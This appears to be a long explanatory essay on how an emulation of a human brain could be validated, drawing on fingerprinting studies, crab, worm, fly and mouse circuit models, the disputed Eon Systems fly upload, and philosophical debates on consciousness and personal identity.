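A high score relative to the noise ceiling can come largely from what all brains have in common. In the Healthy Brain Network data, scans of different people correlated at 0.445, not far below the 0.599 for two scans of the same person. Suppose that each scan consists of a pattern that everybody shares, a pattern peculiar to the person, and noise. The average of a very large number of people's scans would contain almost nothing but the shared pattern, and would correlate with one of Anna's scans at about

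√0.445 ≈ 0.67

So a model of the average brain would match Anna's scan better than her own second scan does, because averaging removes the noise. It would reach 86% of the 0.77 ceiling even though it contained nothing specific to her.

Wiley (2018) reports in *From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction* that Koene, at a Carboncopies workshop, suggested finding a "neural fingerprint", a measurement of brain structure or activity that distinguishes one person from everybody else. If an emulation had Anna's fingerprint, one could judge that it represented her. The average brain would fail this test because it is no closer to Anna than to anyone else. Koene left open how closely two fingerprints would have to match.

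Brain scans can already identify people in this way. In a 2015 study, Emily Finn and colleagues matched scans of 126 people with earlier scans by comparing functional connectivity. *Spine-prints*, a later paper on applying the method to the spinal cord, reports that up to 95% of the matches were correct for people at rest. *Characterizing changes to individual-specific brain signature with age* gives 93% for whole-brain comparisons. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Accuracy depends partly on scan length and the time between scans, so a failed match does not necessarily mean that the two brains differ.

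Identifying a person takes little information, however. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome*, used about 3,300 scans and found that as few as 40 of 64,620 functional connections were enough to identify individuals. Even small random samples worked, so no particular connections were essential. If experts checked a model of Anna's brain against only 40 such connections, it could match them perfectly and still be wrong about the other 99.9%.

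Even a comparison of all the connections would not guarantee a good copy. A model could combine the average brain with the pattern peculiar to Anna at only a fifth of its proper strength. On the same assumptions as before, this model would correlate with Anna's scans at about 0.71 and with other people's at about 0.66. With enough scans to average out the noise, experts would correctly conclude that it was closer to Anna than to anyone else, even though it lacked most of what distinguishes her brain from the average. Such a model could meet the comparative condition at level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale.

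Functional connectivity is also a very coarse measure, since each region contains millions of neurons. The 40 connections can help identify a person, but nothing in the fingerprinting results indicates that they have anything to do with that person's memories.

### How much detail the comparison needs

Experts also disagree about which properties the emulation has to match. In the Roadmap's workshop poll, two participants thought a model coarser than spiking neurons might be enough. Two others thought early emulations might have to track the states or positions of groups of proteins, even if later ones could leave them out. The neuroscientist John Fiala expected spiking neurons to be the minimum for capturing an individual brain, but thought a full account of its computations would probably need at least the chemistry. Others at the workshop thought even capturing individual properties would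 require modelling the electrical currents within each cell.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a larger survey with responses from 312 neuroscientists, found similar uncertainty. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than of molecular details. Yet a majority also thought that reading a memory from a static brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. These views are compatible because a synapse's strength depends partly on its receptor molecules. But a connectome without molecular labels might record the structures described in the first view and lack the molecular information that the majority thought necessary to read a memory.

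The respondents gave a median probability of 41% that an ideally preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75% rather than around the median. Memory specialists gave lower estimates than other neuroscientists (30% against 50%), but there were only 33 specialists and the difference could be due to chance. The sample may not represent the profession, since only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others responded, and most respondents came from a single conference on computational neuroscience.

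Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a small model in as much detail as possible, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour changes noticeably. This would show which details the model could do without, but researchers would still have to compare the original model with living tissue to find out whether it had left out something important.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a "minimal brain emulation" if it meets their minimum requirements, whether or not it is accurate. They assess models on features including the wiring, its ability to change, the variety of cell types, and the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave.

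Their definition of "whole brain" covers any model that includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. The cerebral cortex, which is essential for language and much of memory, contains only about a fifth of those neurons, so a model could lack nearly half of Anna's cortex and still qualify.

### Recording before the scan

The scan destroys the brain, so experts must record Anna's neural spikes, sleep and responses beforehand. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents how likely it was that an emulation could in theory reproduce the original's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40% if the builders had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had detailed recordings from the individual's own brain cells.

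The builders would also want these recordings to set the many properties that the scan does not reveal. Gutzen and colleagues warn that data used to adjust a model cannot then validate it, because the adjustment was meant to make the model match those data. In Koene's workshop proposal, as Wiley describes it, engineers repeatedly estimate the model's properties, test it and correct it. After several rounds, the recordings used for testing have influenced the model too. An independent organiser would therefore have to keep some of Anna's recordings sealed until the builders declared the model finished.

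There may be few recordings to divide. Zanichelli and colleagues note that individual human neurons are recorded only in patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and that these recordings cover very small parts of the brain. The electrodes typically pick up hundreds to a few thousand neurons. A thousand would be fewer than one in 80 million of Anna's neurons, so an emulation could match all of them and still be wrong almost everywhere else. EEG and fMRI cover far more of the brain without surgery, but cannot distinguish individual neurons.

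According to Zanichelli and colleagues, passive recordings of the brain often fail to determine a model's properties uniquely, and researchers learn more by disturbing particular neurons and observing the effects. In animals, they can switch chosen neurons on or off with light. For Anna, a more realistic option is to apply a magnetic pulse to her scalp, record how the disturbance spreads, and compare it with the emulation's calculated response to the same pulse.

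The timing of the recordings also matters. If experts recorded Anna's brain activity at 40 and scanned her brain at 60, the emulation should differ from the recordings because she had changed, and the experts could not tell how much of the difference was error. If a person's brain was preserved without any recordings, experts could still check the emulation's wiring against the microscope images and its neuron models against other people's cells, but they would have no recorded activity from that person to compare with the emulation's.

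## What have animal studies shown about structural validation?

Structural validation assumes that an emulation with the right parts will behave correctly, while the friends-and-family test treats correct behaviour as evidence of the right parts. Researchers can check both assumptions in worms, flies, crabs and mice by mapping an animal's wiring, recording its neurons, switching some of them on or off, and seeing whether a model predicted the result.

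### Different circuits, the same rhythm

Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about 30 neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that controls the stomach muscles. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in turn, and the cycle repeats about every second and a half in lobsters. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely a circuit's parts must be set to produce this rhythm.

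Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They chose five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, ranging from no connection to one that almost completely controls the receiving cell. They then simulated every combination:

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
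|---|---|---|
| The three neurons burst in the natural order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| In addition, 15 features of the timing fall within the range measured in 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The successful circuits varied widely. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce the natural rhythm, and every synapse but one could take any strength tested. Prinz and colleagues then picked one circuit with a fast rhythm and looked for others whose timing differed from it by less than 10% on all 15 features. They found 534, and most synapses in these circuits still varied over the full range of strengths.

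Identifying one circuit among 20 million takes about 24 yes-or-no answers. About one circuit in 45 produces a natural rhythm, so knowing that a circuit does so gives as much information as between five and six answers. Knowing that it closely matches one particular rhythm gives as much as about 15. Behaviour therefore rules out most wrong circuits but still leaves hundreds that differ greatly inside.

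This degeneracy complicates structural validation too. An emulation of Anna whose synapses differed slightly from hers might work as well as one that matched. But giving every synapse a typical value might make the emulation fail. Suppose a circuit works only when the strengths of two connections multiply to 16. One animal has strengths of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. A modeller who averages the two animals gets 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so the model fails. Prinz and colleagues conclude that a network's output depends on how its values combine. Anna's engineers would therefore risk a similar failure if they filled gaps in her scan with averages from other people's cells.

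A simulation can show that a circuit would work, but not that any lobster has it. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models could establish that real circuits vary so widely. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, connected living crab neurons, one at a time, to a simulated neuron and tried 49 combinations of settings for each. Neurons of the same type differed at least twofold in their electrical properties, yet each could produce similar activity at some settings. This supports the principle that different circuits can behave alike, though the circuits tested were half artificial.

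### Circuits under stress

Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions can still respond differently to stress. In 2012 Lamont Tang and colleagues warmed stomatogastric ganglia removed from crabs. Between 7 and 23°C, the neurons kept the same relative timing in every animal. Above 23°C, the timing varied more between animals, and at extreme temperatures the rhythm broke down until the tissue cooled. The researchers suggested that the heat exposed differences between the animals' circuits that moderate temperatures had hidden.

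*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later modelling paper, starts from 100 circuits with different settings but similar rhythms and tests how much change each can tolerate. The rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. This complicates emulation because these electrical properties, which seem to matter more in this circuit, are among those the builders must estimate even with a scan.

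Experts who compared Anna's emulation only with recordings of her resting could therefore approve a model that would fail when she had a fever. They would also need recordings of her under strain, such as those from the drug and sleep-loss tests described earlier. Mild strain might not be enough, since the crabs' circuits looked alike over a range of 16 degrees, but severe strain would be dangerous for a living person.

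Even testing under several kinds of stress may not narrow the possibilities to one circuit. Prinz and colleagues expected fewer models to qualify if the models also had to respond correctly to the chemicals that adjust the rhythm. In later simulations, models that responded correctly to dopamine, or to a drug that blocks potassium channels, still differed widely in some of their settings.

### The same wiring, different activity

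The converse problem is that one wiring diagram can produce several kinds of activity. Consider a neuron that excites itself through a connection of strength w. Let r(t) be its activity at step t, and let g be its gain, meaning how strongly it responds to input:

r(t+1) = g × w × r(t)

The connectome shows that w is 0.5 but does not show g.

| Gain | Activity over four steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
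| 1 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | The activity dies away |
| 2 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | The activity persists, as it might in a short-term memory |
| 3 | 100, 150, 225, 337.5 | The activity grows out of control |

All three rows have identical wiring. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) therefore calls structurally realistic models of spiking neurons "necessarily underconstrained", even when modellers use the best available wiring data.

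Recording some of the neurons can remove much of this ambiguity. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) measured how much, using pairs of artificial networks. The "teacher" stood in for a real brain. The "student" had the teacher's exact wiring but not its neurons' gains and other properties. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched recordings of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from a larva's movement circuits and the other from the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

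Recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the others well above chance, but predictions for unrecorded neurons failed when the student did not have the wiring. The wiring is therefore valuable, though insufficient on its own, because it makes it possible to learn about many neurons from a few recordings.

In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, the minimum number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns it contains, and not on the size of the network. Suppose the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of the same five patterns. Recording a few well-chosen neurons may be enough to determine how strongly each pattern is present, and from that one can work out what every neuron is doing. If the 1,000 neurons all vary independently, no small sample is enough. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar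 also estimate which neurons would be most useful to record.

This is the most encouraging result for validating a human emulation from sparse recordings, but the student had perfect wiring and the same kind of model neurons as the teacher, and Anna's emulation would have neither advantage. Nobody knows the dimensionality of a person's whole mental life, and it is probably far higher than that of a fly's sense of direction. In other simulations, models fitted to a small part of a circuit have reproduced the recordings through a different mechanism from the circuit's.

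### Signals outside the worm's wiring

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of nearly all its wiring in 1986. If wiring determined activity in any animal, one might expect it to in this one.

In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues tested whether anatomy predicts how signals travel between neurons in living worms. They used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, in the rest of the head. Their measurements covered 23,433 pairs of neurons and differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Some neurons affected others without any direct connection. Using mutant worms, the team traced part of the discrepancy to neuropeptides, chemical messengers that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. The measured signals also predicted the worms' spontaneous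 activity better than the anatomy did.

An emulation of a worm could therefore pass the wiring stage of structural validation perfectly and still fail the comparison of circuit activity. Its builders would need to know which cells release which peptides and which cells have receptors for them, and electron microscopy reveals little of this.

Worm models have improved as researchers have added other data to the wiring. In their 2025 review, Zanichelli and colleagues report that several such models reproduce particular behaviours. BAAIWorm, which a team in Beijing published in December 2024, contains detailed models of 136 neurons and controls a simulated body that zigzags towards a target, as nearly all real worms do. Because the movement is so common, reproducing it falls far short of copying an individual worm.

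The data needed to validate an emulation of a complete worm do not yet exist. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, datasets that combine the wiring and activity of the same individual are exceptionally rare, and usually lack the molecular details a model needs. No one has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Zanichelli's team recommends collecting all these kinds of data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, to find out which details an emulation can omit before anyone attempts a mammal.

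### What a fly's wiring can predict

Models built from wiring have been more successful in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a fly's connectome into a model of 127,400 neurons. When a model neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. This change gradually fades, and a neuron fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit others. The researchers adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, and took every other value from earlier work.

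The researchers first stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. In a hungry fly, sugar makes the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, extend. In every simulation, the signal reached the neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. When the researchers randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, the signal reached that neuron in only one simulation out of 100, so the prediction depended on the fly's actual wiring.

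The model also made new predictions. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but in the model these neurons suppressed feeding. Bitter taste could suppress feeding completely even when the sugar was strong, but the model predicted that these neurons could not. Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in living flies and found both predictions correct.

Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but had no such effect in Shiu and colleagues' model. Phantom appears to inhibit a second type of neuron, which inhibits a third that drives feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in a living fly the second type is normally active, so Phantom silences it and stops it from inhibiting the third. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. The model could have every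 synapse in this chain right and still produce the wrong behaviour, because its resting activity is wrong.

The model's predictions were also wrong for a neuron type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm experiments as a reason to expect poor results wherever such signals matter.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took another approach. They built a network from the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits and adjusted the unknown properties until it could detect motion in videos. The network predicted how individual types of neuron respond to moving images, even though it had not been trained on any neural recordings. However, different training runs gave different results, and only some of the networks reproduced certain cells' known preferences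 for particular directions, so the right wiring and success at the task did not together guarantee the right activity.

### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

Both fly models were part of the system behind the disputed upload of March 2026. Eon Systems' chief executive, Andregg (2026), announced the upload on 8 March under the title *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. In the company's video, a virtual fly follows a taste trail towards some banana, stops to clean itself when virtual dust collects on it, and then eats.

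Two days later, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes a combination of existing models, each with a separate job. The body, NeuroMechFly, came from the Swiss university EPFL and has 87 joints and simulated sight and smell.

| Part | What it did in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Brain model | Turned taste and touch signals into activity in a few output neurons |
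| Vision model | Predicted activity in the visual neurons, with little effect on what the fly did |
| Body model | Moved the joints, using programs trained to imitate the movements of real flies |
| Eon's interface | Converted events in the virtual world into neural activity, and neural activity into commands |

When dust collected on the fly, for instance, the interface activated touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. In the brain model, the signal then reached neurons that trigger grooming in real flies. The interface detected their activity and sent a grooming command to the body, whose own program moved the legs. Brain and body exchanged information every 15 milliseconds. More than 1,000 neurons carry signals from a fly's brain towards its body, and the interface read only a few of them.

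The Carboncopies Foundation objected that this arrangement could hide almost any fault in the brain model, because a body that can already walk will turn a weak or badly timed signal into a normal step. In the foundation's view, a random number generator or a model of another animal's brain could have produced similar fly-like behaviour. It also objected that the virtual world was too simple. There may have been only one sensible action at each moment, which would make it impossible to tell whether the brain model had selected any of them.

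This is convincing as a criticism of the movements, because realistic walking is no evidence of a copied brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a different virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network trained on recordings of real flies.

The objection is weaker for the choice between behaviours. A random generator would sometimes make the fly eat where there was no food. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the model's connections, the sugar signal almost never reached the feeding neuron, so it probably did matter that Eon used a fly's wiring. Eon could test how much it mattered by connecting the same body to a shuffled brain model, or to a random generator, and comparing the videos. Its technical account reports no such control.

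Eon had already conceded much of the case in its technical account, before the foundation's article appeared. The company wrote that it had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the contribution of vision was somewhat "decorative". It also wrote that the model largely lacks hunger, learning and hormones, and that the results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. These admissions are hard to reconcile with Andregg's announcement.

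The account defends the use of so few output neurons by comparing them to the controls of a car. Someone who knows the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. Carboncopies accepts that steering an emulation's body this way may be fine. But if the skill comes from the body, only the brain model's decisions or internal activity can show that the model is accurate, and the video showed very few decisions.

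Critics have suggested checks of the model's internal activity. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether the model showed the "bump" of activity by which a fly keeps track of its heading. In a real fly, the bump moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, and it can persist without visual input. Shiu and colleagues mention that a similar model of simple spiking neurons has reproduced this activity, so the comparison would be practical. Carboncopies would also compare the model with a living fly when neither is performing a task, because a body program could not then produce the correct behaviour for the model.

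Neither party could have shown that Eon had copied a particular fly. The connectome came from one female, but nobody had recorded her brain activity before cutting her brain into sections, and the model could not learn. Even a perfect match with living flies would have shown only that the model reproduced the behaviour of a generic fly, roughly level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads.

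### Where the 95% figure comes from

Many reports of the upload gave a figure for its accuracy. Human Progress reproduced a post from the newsletter The Innermost Loop saying that Shiu and colleagues' model had "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Futurism wrote that the model had predicted the behaviour "of the simulated fly" with that accuracy, although the model had no simulated body in 2024.

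Shiu and colleagues report "greater than 90%". The higher number probably comes from an experiment on 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. For each type, the researchers used the model to predict whether activating those neurons would make the fly extend its proboscis, then activated them with light in ten living flies.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
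| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model correctly predicted the effect of 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Because 92 of the types had no effect on the proboscis, a program that always predicted "no extension" would have been right 87% of the time without using a connectome. The model identified 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, which is impressive for such a simple model but less so than the 95% overall accuracy.

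Andregg instead claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the uploaded fly. This matches another total in the 2024 paper, where 91% of 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. Some of those predictions were about behaviour, while others were about which neurons respond to a taste or a touch. The figure fell to 84% when Shiu and colleagues left out the 106 types of neuron, which included many easy negatives.

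Both percentages therefore describe a brain model without a body, tested mainly on feeding and grooming. They do not measure how closely the virtual fly in the video behaved like a real one, or how accurately the other 100,000 or so neurons were firing.

### Predicting activity without copying the wiring

In mice, researchers have predicted neural activity accurately without using a connectome. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a model of the mouse visual cortex, which processes images. They recorded neurons in several mice watching videos and trained an artificial network to predict the responses. The network then predicted responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, such as noise patterns. It also worked for new mice after a little further training on each.

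If experts checked an emulation of Anna only by showing it pictures and comparing the activity of its neurons with hers, an artificial network of this sort might pass. Comparing neural activity is therefore not enough to rule out an imitator, which can imitate recordings of neurons just as it can imitate messages. The imitation would be narrow, though, as the mouse model covers only vision and the recorded neurons, not what a mouse remembers about its cage.

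Wang and colleagues could also predict a neuron's anatomical type and aspects of its connections from the values the model had learned for that neuron. They could check these predictions because another project had mapped the wiring of a mouse whose neural activity had also been recorded. So function and structure constrain each other, even when a modeller starts from only one of them.

Predicting how neurons respond to interference is a harder test than matching recordings of their ordinary activity. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests whether networks fitted to recordings from mice can predict what happens when experimenters use light to alter the activity of some neurons. Standard artificial networks did poorly, even though they had learned to match the ordinary recordings. Adding biological features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory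 neurons, improved some of the predictions. Disturbing parts of a model is likely to reveal if it produces the right activity through the wrong mechanism.

Experimenters can also learn about the inside of a brain by interfering with it and observing how behaviour changes. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced one type of visual neuron at a time in male flies and observed how their courtship changed. They then trained an artificial network to reproduce the courtship, switching off a corresponding unit whenever the data came from a fly with silenced neurons. The network never received any recordings of neural activity, yet its units' responses largely matched those of the real neurons in the five types the researchers recorded.

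Behaviour can thus be good evidence about internal workings when it includes the effects of known changes inside the brain. Anna's friends would have no such evidence, because they have only seen her with all her neurons working. Doctors could not silence her neurons one type at a time, so her emulation's examiners would have to rely on the drugs and magnetic pulses already described.

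## Would passing both tests show that the copy is conscious or that the person has survived?

Suppose Anna's emulation passes both a well-designed friends-and-family test and structural validation. That would be enough for a historian who wants Anna's recollections, or a colleague who wants her help with a design, because they need only an accurate copy. But anyone deciding whether to switch the emulation off would want to know whether it feels anything, and Anna would want to know before the scan whether she would wake up afterwards. Sandberg and Bostrom set these questions aside as levels 6b and 6c.

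### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) argued in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that experience depends entirely on functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects that links a system's inputs, internal states and outputs. He claimed that two systems with the same organisation in fine enough detail, whatever they are made of, have the same qualia, which are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of a tomato.

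In the "fading qualia" argument, surgeons replace Anna's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron did, so her behaviour never changes. The argument starts from the assumption that the finished silicon brain has no experience.

1. At some point during the replacement, Anna's experience must disappear.
2. It might disappear suddenly, when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. This is hard to believe, because a single neuron rarely makes so much difference.
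3. Otherwise it fades gradually. Halfway through, Anna looks at a tomato and has only a tepid pink experience, but sincerely says that she sees bright red.
4. She would then be wrong about almost everything she was experiencing, although she was attentive and thinking clearly. Chalmers considers this very implausible, and concludes that the silicon brain is conscious.

In his "dancing qualia" argument, Chalmers supposes instead that the silicon brain sees blue where Anna saw red. Somewhere in the series, two brains must differ in only a small part but have noticeably different experiences. The surgeons install both versions of that part in Anna's head, with a switch between them. Each time they flip the switch, the tomato changes colour for her, but she notices nothing because the rest of her brain receives the same signals as before. Chalmers finds this just as hard to believe.

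Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find it absurd that a person's experience could change without their noticing. If the surgeons alter the back of the brain but the signals reaching the front stay exactly the same, introspection could easily miss the change. The fading argument has a similar weakness. A sceptic who distrusts the finished silicon brain when it claims to see red has little reason to trust Anna's reports once chips have replaced half her neurons. The thought experiments therefore make Chalmers's principle plausible without proving it.

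The principle also leaves open whether a computer could have the organisation that consciousness requires. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can achieve that organisation.

If the argument is sound, examiners need to check the emulation's internal organisation. Every stage of the replacement preserves the causes and effects inside Anna's brain, so the argument doesn't apply to a system that merely produces the same replies. Block's list of conversations could match everything Anna said without sharing any of her brain's organisation. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore rely on structural validation and treat the family's verdict only as indirect evidence about the emulation's internal workings.

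Even then, the principle covers only systems with the same organisation. It does not specify how much a small error in the emulation would change what the emulation felt.

### The same program on different machines

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, leads to the opposite verdict on emulations that run on ordinary computers. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, begin with features they consider self-evident in every experience. One is that experience is unified. Seeing the word "HONEYMOON" is not the same as separately seeing "HONEY" on the left and "MOON" on the right. They work out from such features what a physical system must be like to have experiences. The theory uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure, roughly, how far the causal structure of a whole system goes beyond that of its parts taken separately.

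Two simple devices illustrate the idea. The first has two switches, one on and one off, and at every tick each switch copies the other's last position, so a lamp connected to one of them blinks on and off forever. The second is a long chain of switches, set alternately on and off, in which each switch passes its position to the next. A lamp at the end blinks in the same way until the chain runs out. The switches in the pair affect each other, but influence in the chain runs in only one direction, so on this theory the chain's Φ is zero.

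*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the brain and a functionally equivalent digital simulation as a much larger pair of this kind. Tononi and Koch conclude that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". In their view, consciousness depends on how the computer's physical components affect one another, which the software does not change. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the computer would probably break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure. But a silicon brain whose physical causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a person.

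Engineers could therefore run Anna's emulation on an ordinary computer and on brain-like hardware, and only the second might be conscious. Her family would hear the same replies from both, and the experts would read the same values for every modelled neuron. The experts would also have to examine the hardware to satisfy a supporter of the theory, and neither test requires that.

The theory has some evidence in its favour. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but Tononi and Koch note that patients who lose nearly all of it do not report any loss of consciousness. Consciousness evidently does not depend simply on the number of neurons. However, the cerebellum also differs from the cortex in its functional organisation, so this evidence does not favour Tononi over Chalmers.

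The theory's implications for computers are also disputed. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Chalmers asked why an ordinary computer should not have some part or level of description with a Φ above zero, since the theory requires searching all of a system's parts and levels for the highest Φ. Even if it did, a small score in one circuit would not amount to Anna's experience. Asking the emulation would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect it to describe its experiences just as Anna would.

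### Sharing a description or sharing causes

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes simulations of the brain from duplicates of it. It defines a simulation broadly, as any system whose physical states can be mapped onto a mathematical model of the brain, so an emulation on an ordinary computer would count as one. A duplicate must also have the brain's relevant measurable properties and work by the same relevant causal processes.

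The paper illustrates this with a model of a forest fire in which burning trees ignite their neighbours. A computer can simulate the fire with patterns of electric charge, but nothing burns. Students could instead put candles on a chessboard and light them according to the model's rules. The candles would burn, but the students would be spreading the fire. Only a board of matches standing close enough to light one another would duplicate the forest fire, because heat would spread the flames.

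To apply the distinction to brains, the paper uses a 2008 model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. It derives six criteria for a duplicate:

1. It contains vast numbers of parts with the measurable properties of neurons, such as capacitance, potential and current, and of parts with those of synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts produce spikes in electrical potential.
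3. Its activity depends on the transport of ions (charged atoms or molecules).
4. Dopamine and enzymes affect the synapse-like parts.
5. The synapse-like parts change over both short and long periods.
6. The neuron-like and synapse-like parts have the appropriate connections.

An emulation on an ordinary computer fails the first criterion because its modelled voltages are only numbers in memory. When a modelled voltage doubles, the physical charges that encode it do not double. Some existing device meets each criterion, except possibly the sixth, but no device comes close to meeting them all.

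The paper describes the view that consciousness requires a duplicate but does not argue for it. It attributes the view to critics of the idea that the mind is a computation, such as the philosopher John Searle, who held that a machine would need the brain's causal powers. The criteria also depend on the chosen model. An artificial heart duplicates a real one as a pump, but not as living tissue. Similarly, ion transport might be essential to experience, or it might only be how biological cells happen to produce spikes. Deciding between these possibilities would take a theory of which properties matter for consciousness, which the criteria do not provide.

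The distinction does expose the replacement argument's assumption that a chip could reproduce a neuron's effects without sharing its chemistry. The paper quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's objection that a perfect substitute for a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate". A neuron reacts to the chemicals around it as well as to incoming spikes. A chip that reproduced all of the neuron's effects on its neighbours might have to share much of its chemistry, and then the argument would not show that silicon could replace the neuron.

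### What a connectome would reproduce

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2021), in *Everything and More*, doubts that reproducing a person's connectome would reproduce their mind. A connectome leaves out neuropeptides, for example, as the worm's wiring map does. Drugs can make someone calm or excited without altering the wiring, and hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour. In Mandelbaum's example, a copy made from an energetic person's connectome might be sluggish.

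Mandelbaum's concern extends to motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation that felt nothing might have no desires. Some philosophers hold that beliefs require desires, because a state is a belief partly in virtue of combining with desires to cause action. On that view, an unfeeling emulation might compute without having either beliefs or desires.

These are good reasons not to trust a connectome on its own, but they are weaker reasons to doubt an emulation that has passed both tests. Anna's family would notice if she had become sluggish or stopped wanting anything. Experts who tested the emulation's response to alcohol would discover that its chemistry was missing, and its builders could then model it. This remedy assumes that function still determines the mind, but at a level below the neuron, a view Mandelbaum calls "subneural functionalism".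 He warns that emulation could then be far harder, since the builders might need to copy the brain molecule by molecule.

Mandelbaum's other alternative is the biological theory of consciousness, which holds that experience requires the specific biological machinery of the brain. An emulation that simulated the brain's chemistry perfectly in software would still lack that machinery. He claims only that the theory remains a serious possibility.

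Ned Block uses a memory experiment to argue that being conscious of something cannot simply mean being able to report it. People briefly see three rows of four letters. If a signal then indicates which row to report, they can name three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. Without the signal, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw every letter, although they could report only a few.

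If Block is right about the letters, a copy could report exactly what Anna would and still lack part of her experience. Other researchers interpret the results differently, however, and a functional theory could allow for experiences that people cannot report.

### Two copies of Anna

Even a copy that was certainly conscious might not be Anna. Suppose engineers start her emulation on two computers. Both copies would pass the same tests of similarity, but at most one could be numerically identical to her, so passing cannot establish identity. A more accurate test would only show more precisely how similar each copy was to her.

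One could reply that an emulation is Anna as long as there is only one of it. But then whether B was Anna would depend on whether somebody had started C in another building, which nobody could discover by examining B.

The philosopher Derek Parfit avoided the problem by arguing that what matters is psychological continuity rather than identity. This continuity consists of the links of memory and character that connect a person to their future self. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a machine that records every atom of a traveller's body and builds a replica on Mars. Anna could be psychologically continuous with both B and C. Someone who agrees with Parfit would find tests of fidelity much more informative, because they measure the continuity he thought mattered.

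Wiley also regards personal identity as psychological, but holds that it can branch, so B and C both continue Anna's life. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, note that some who hold this view treat each branch as a distinct person from the start. On that version, switching B off would kill someone even if C kept running.

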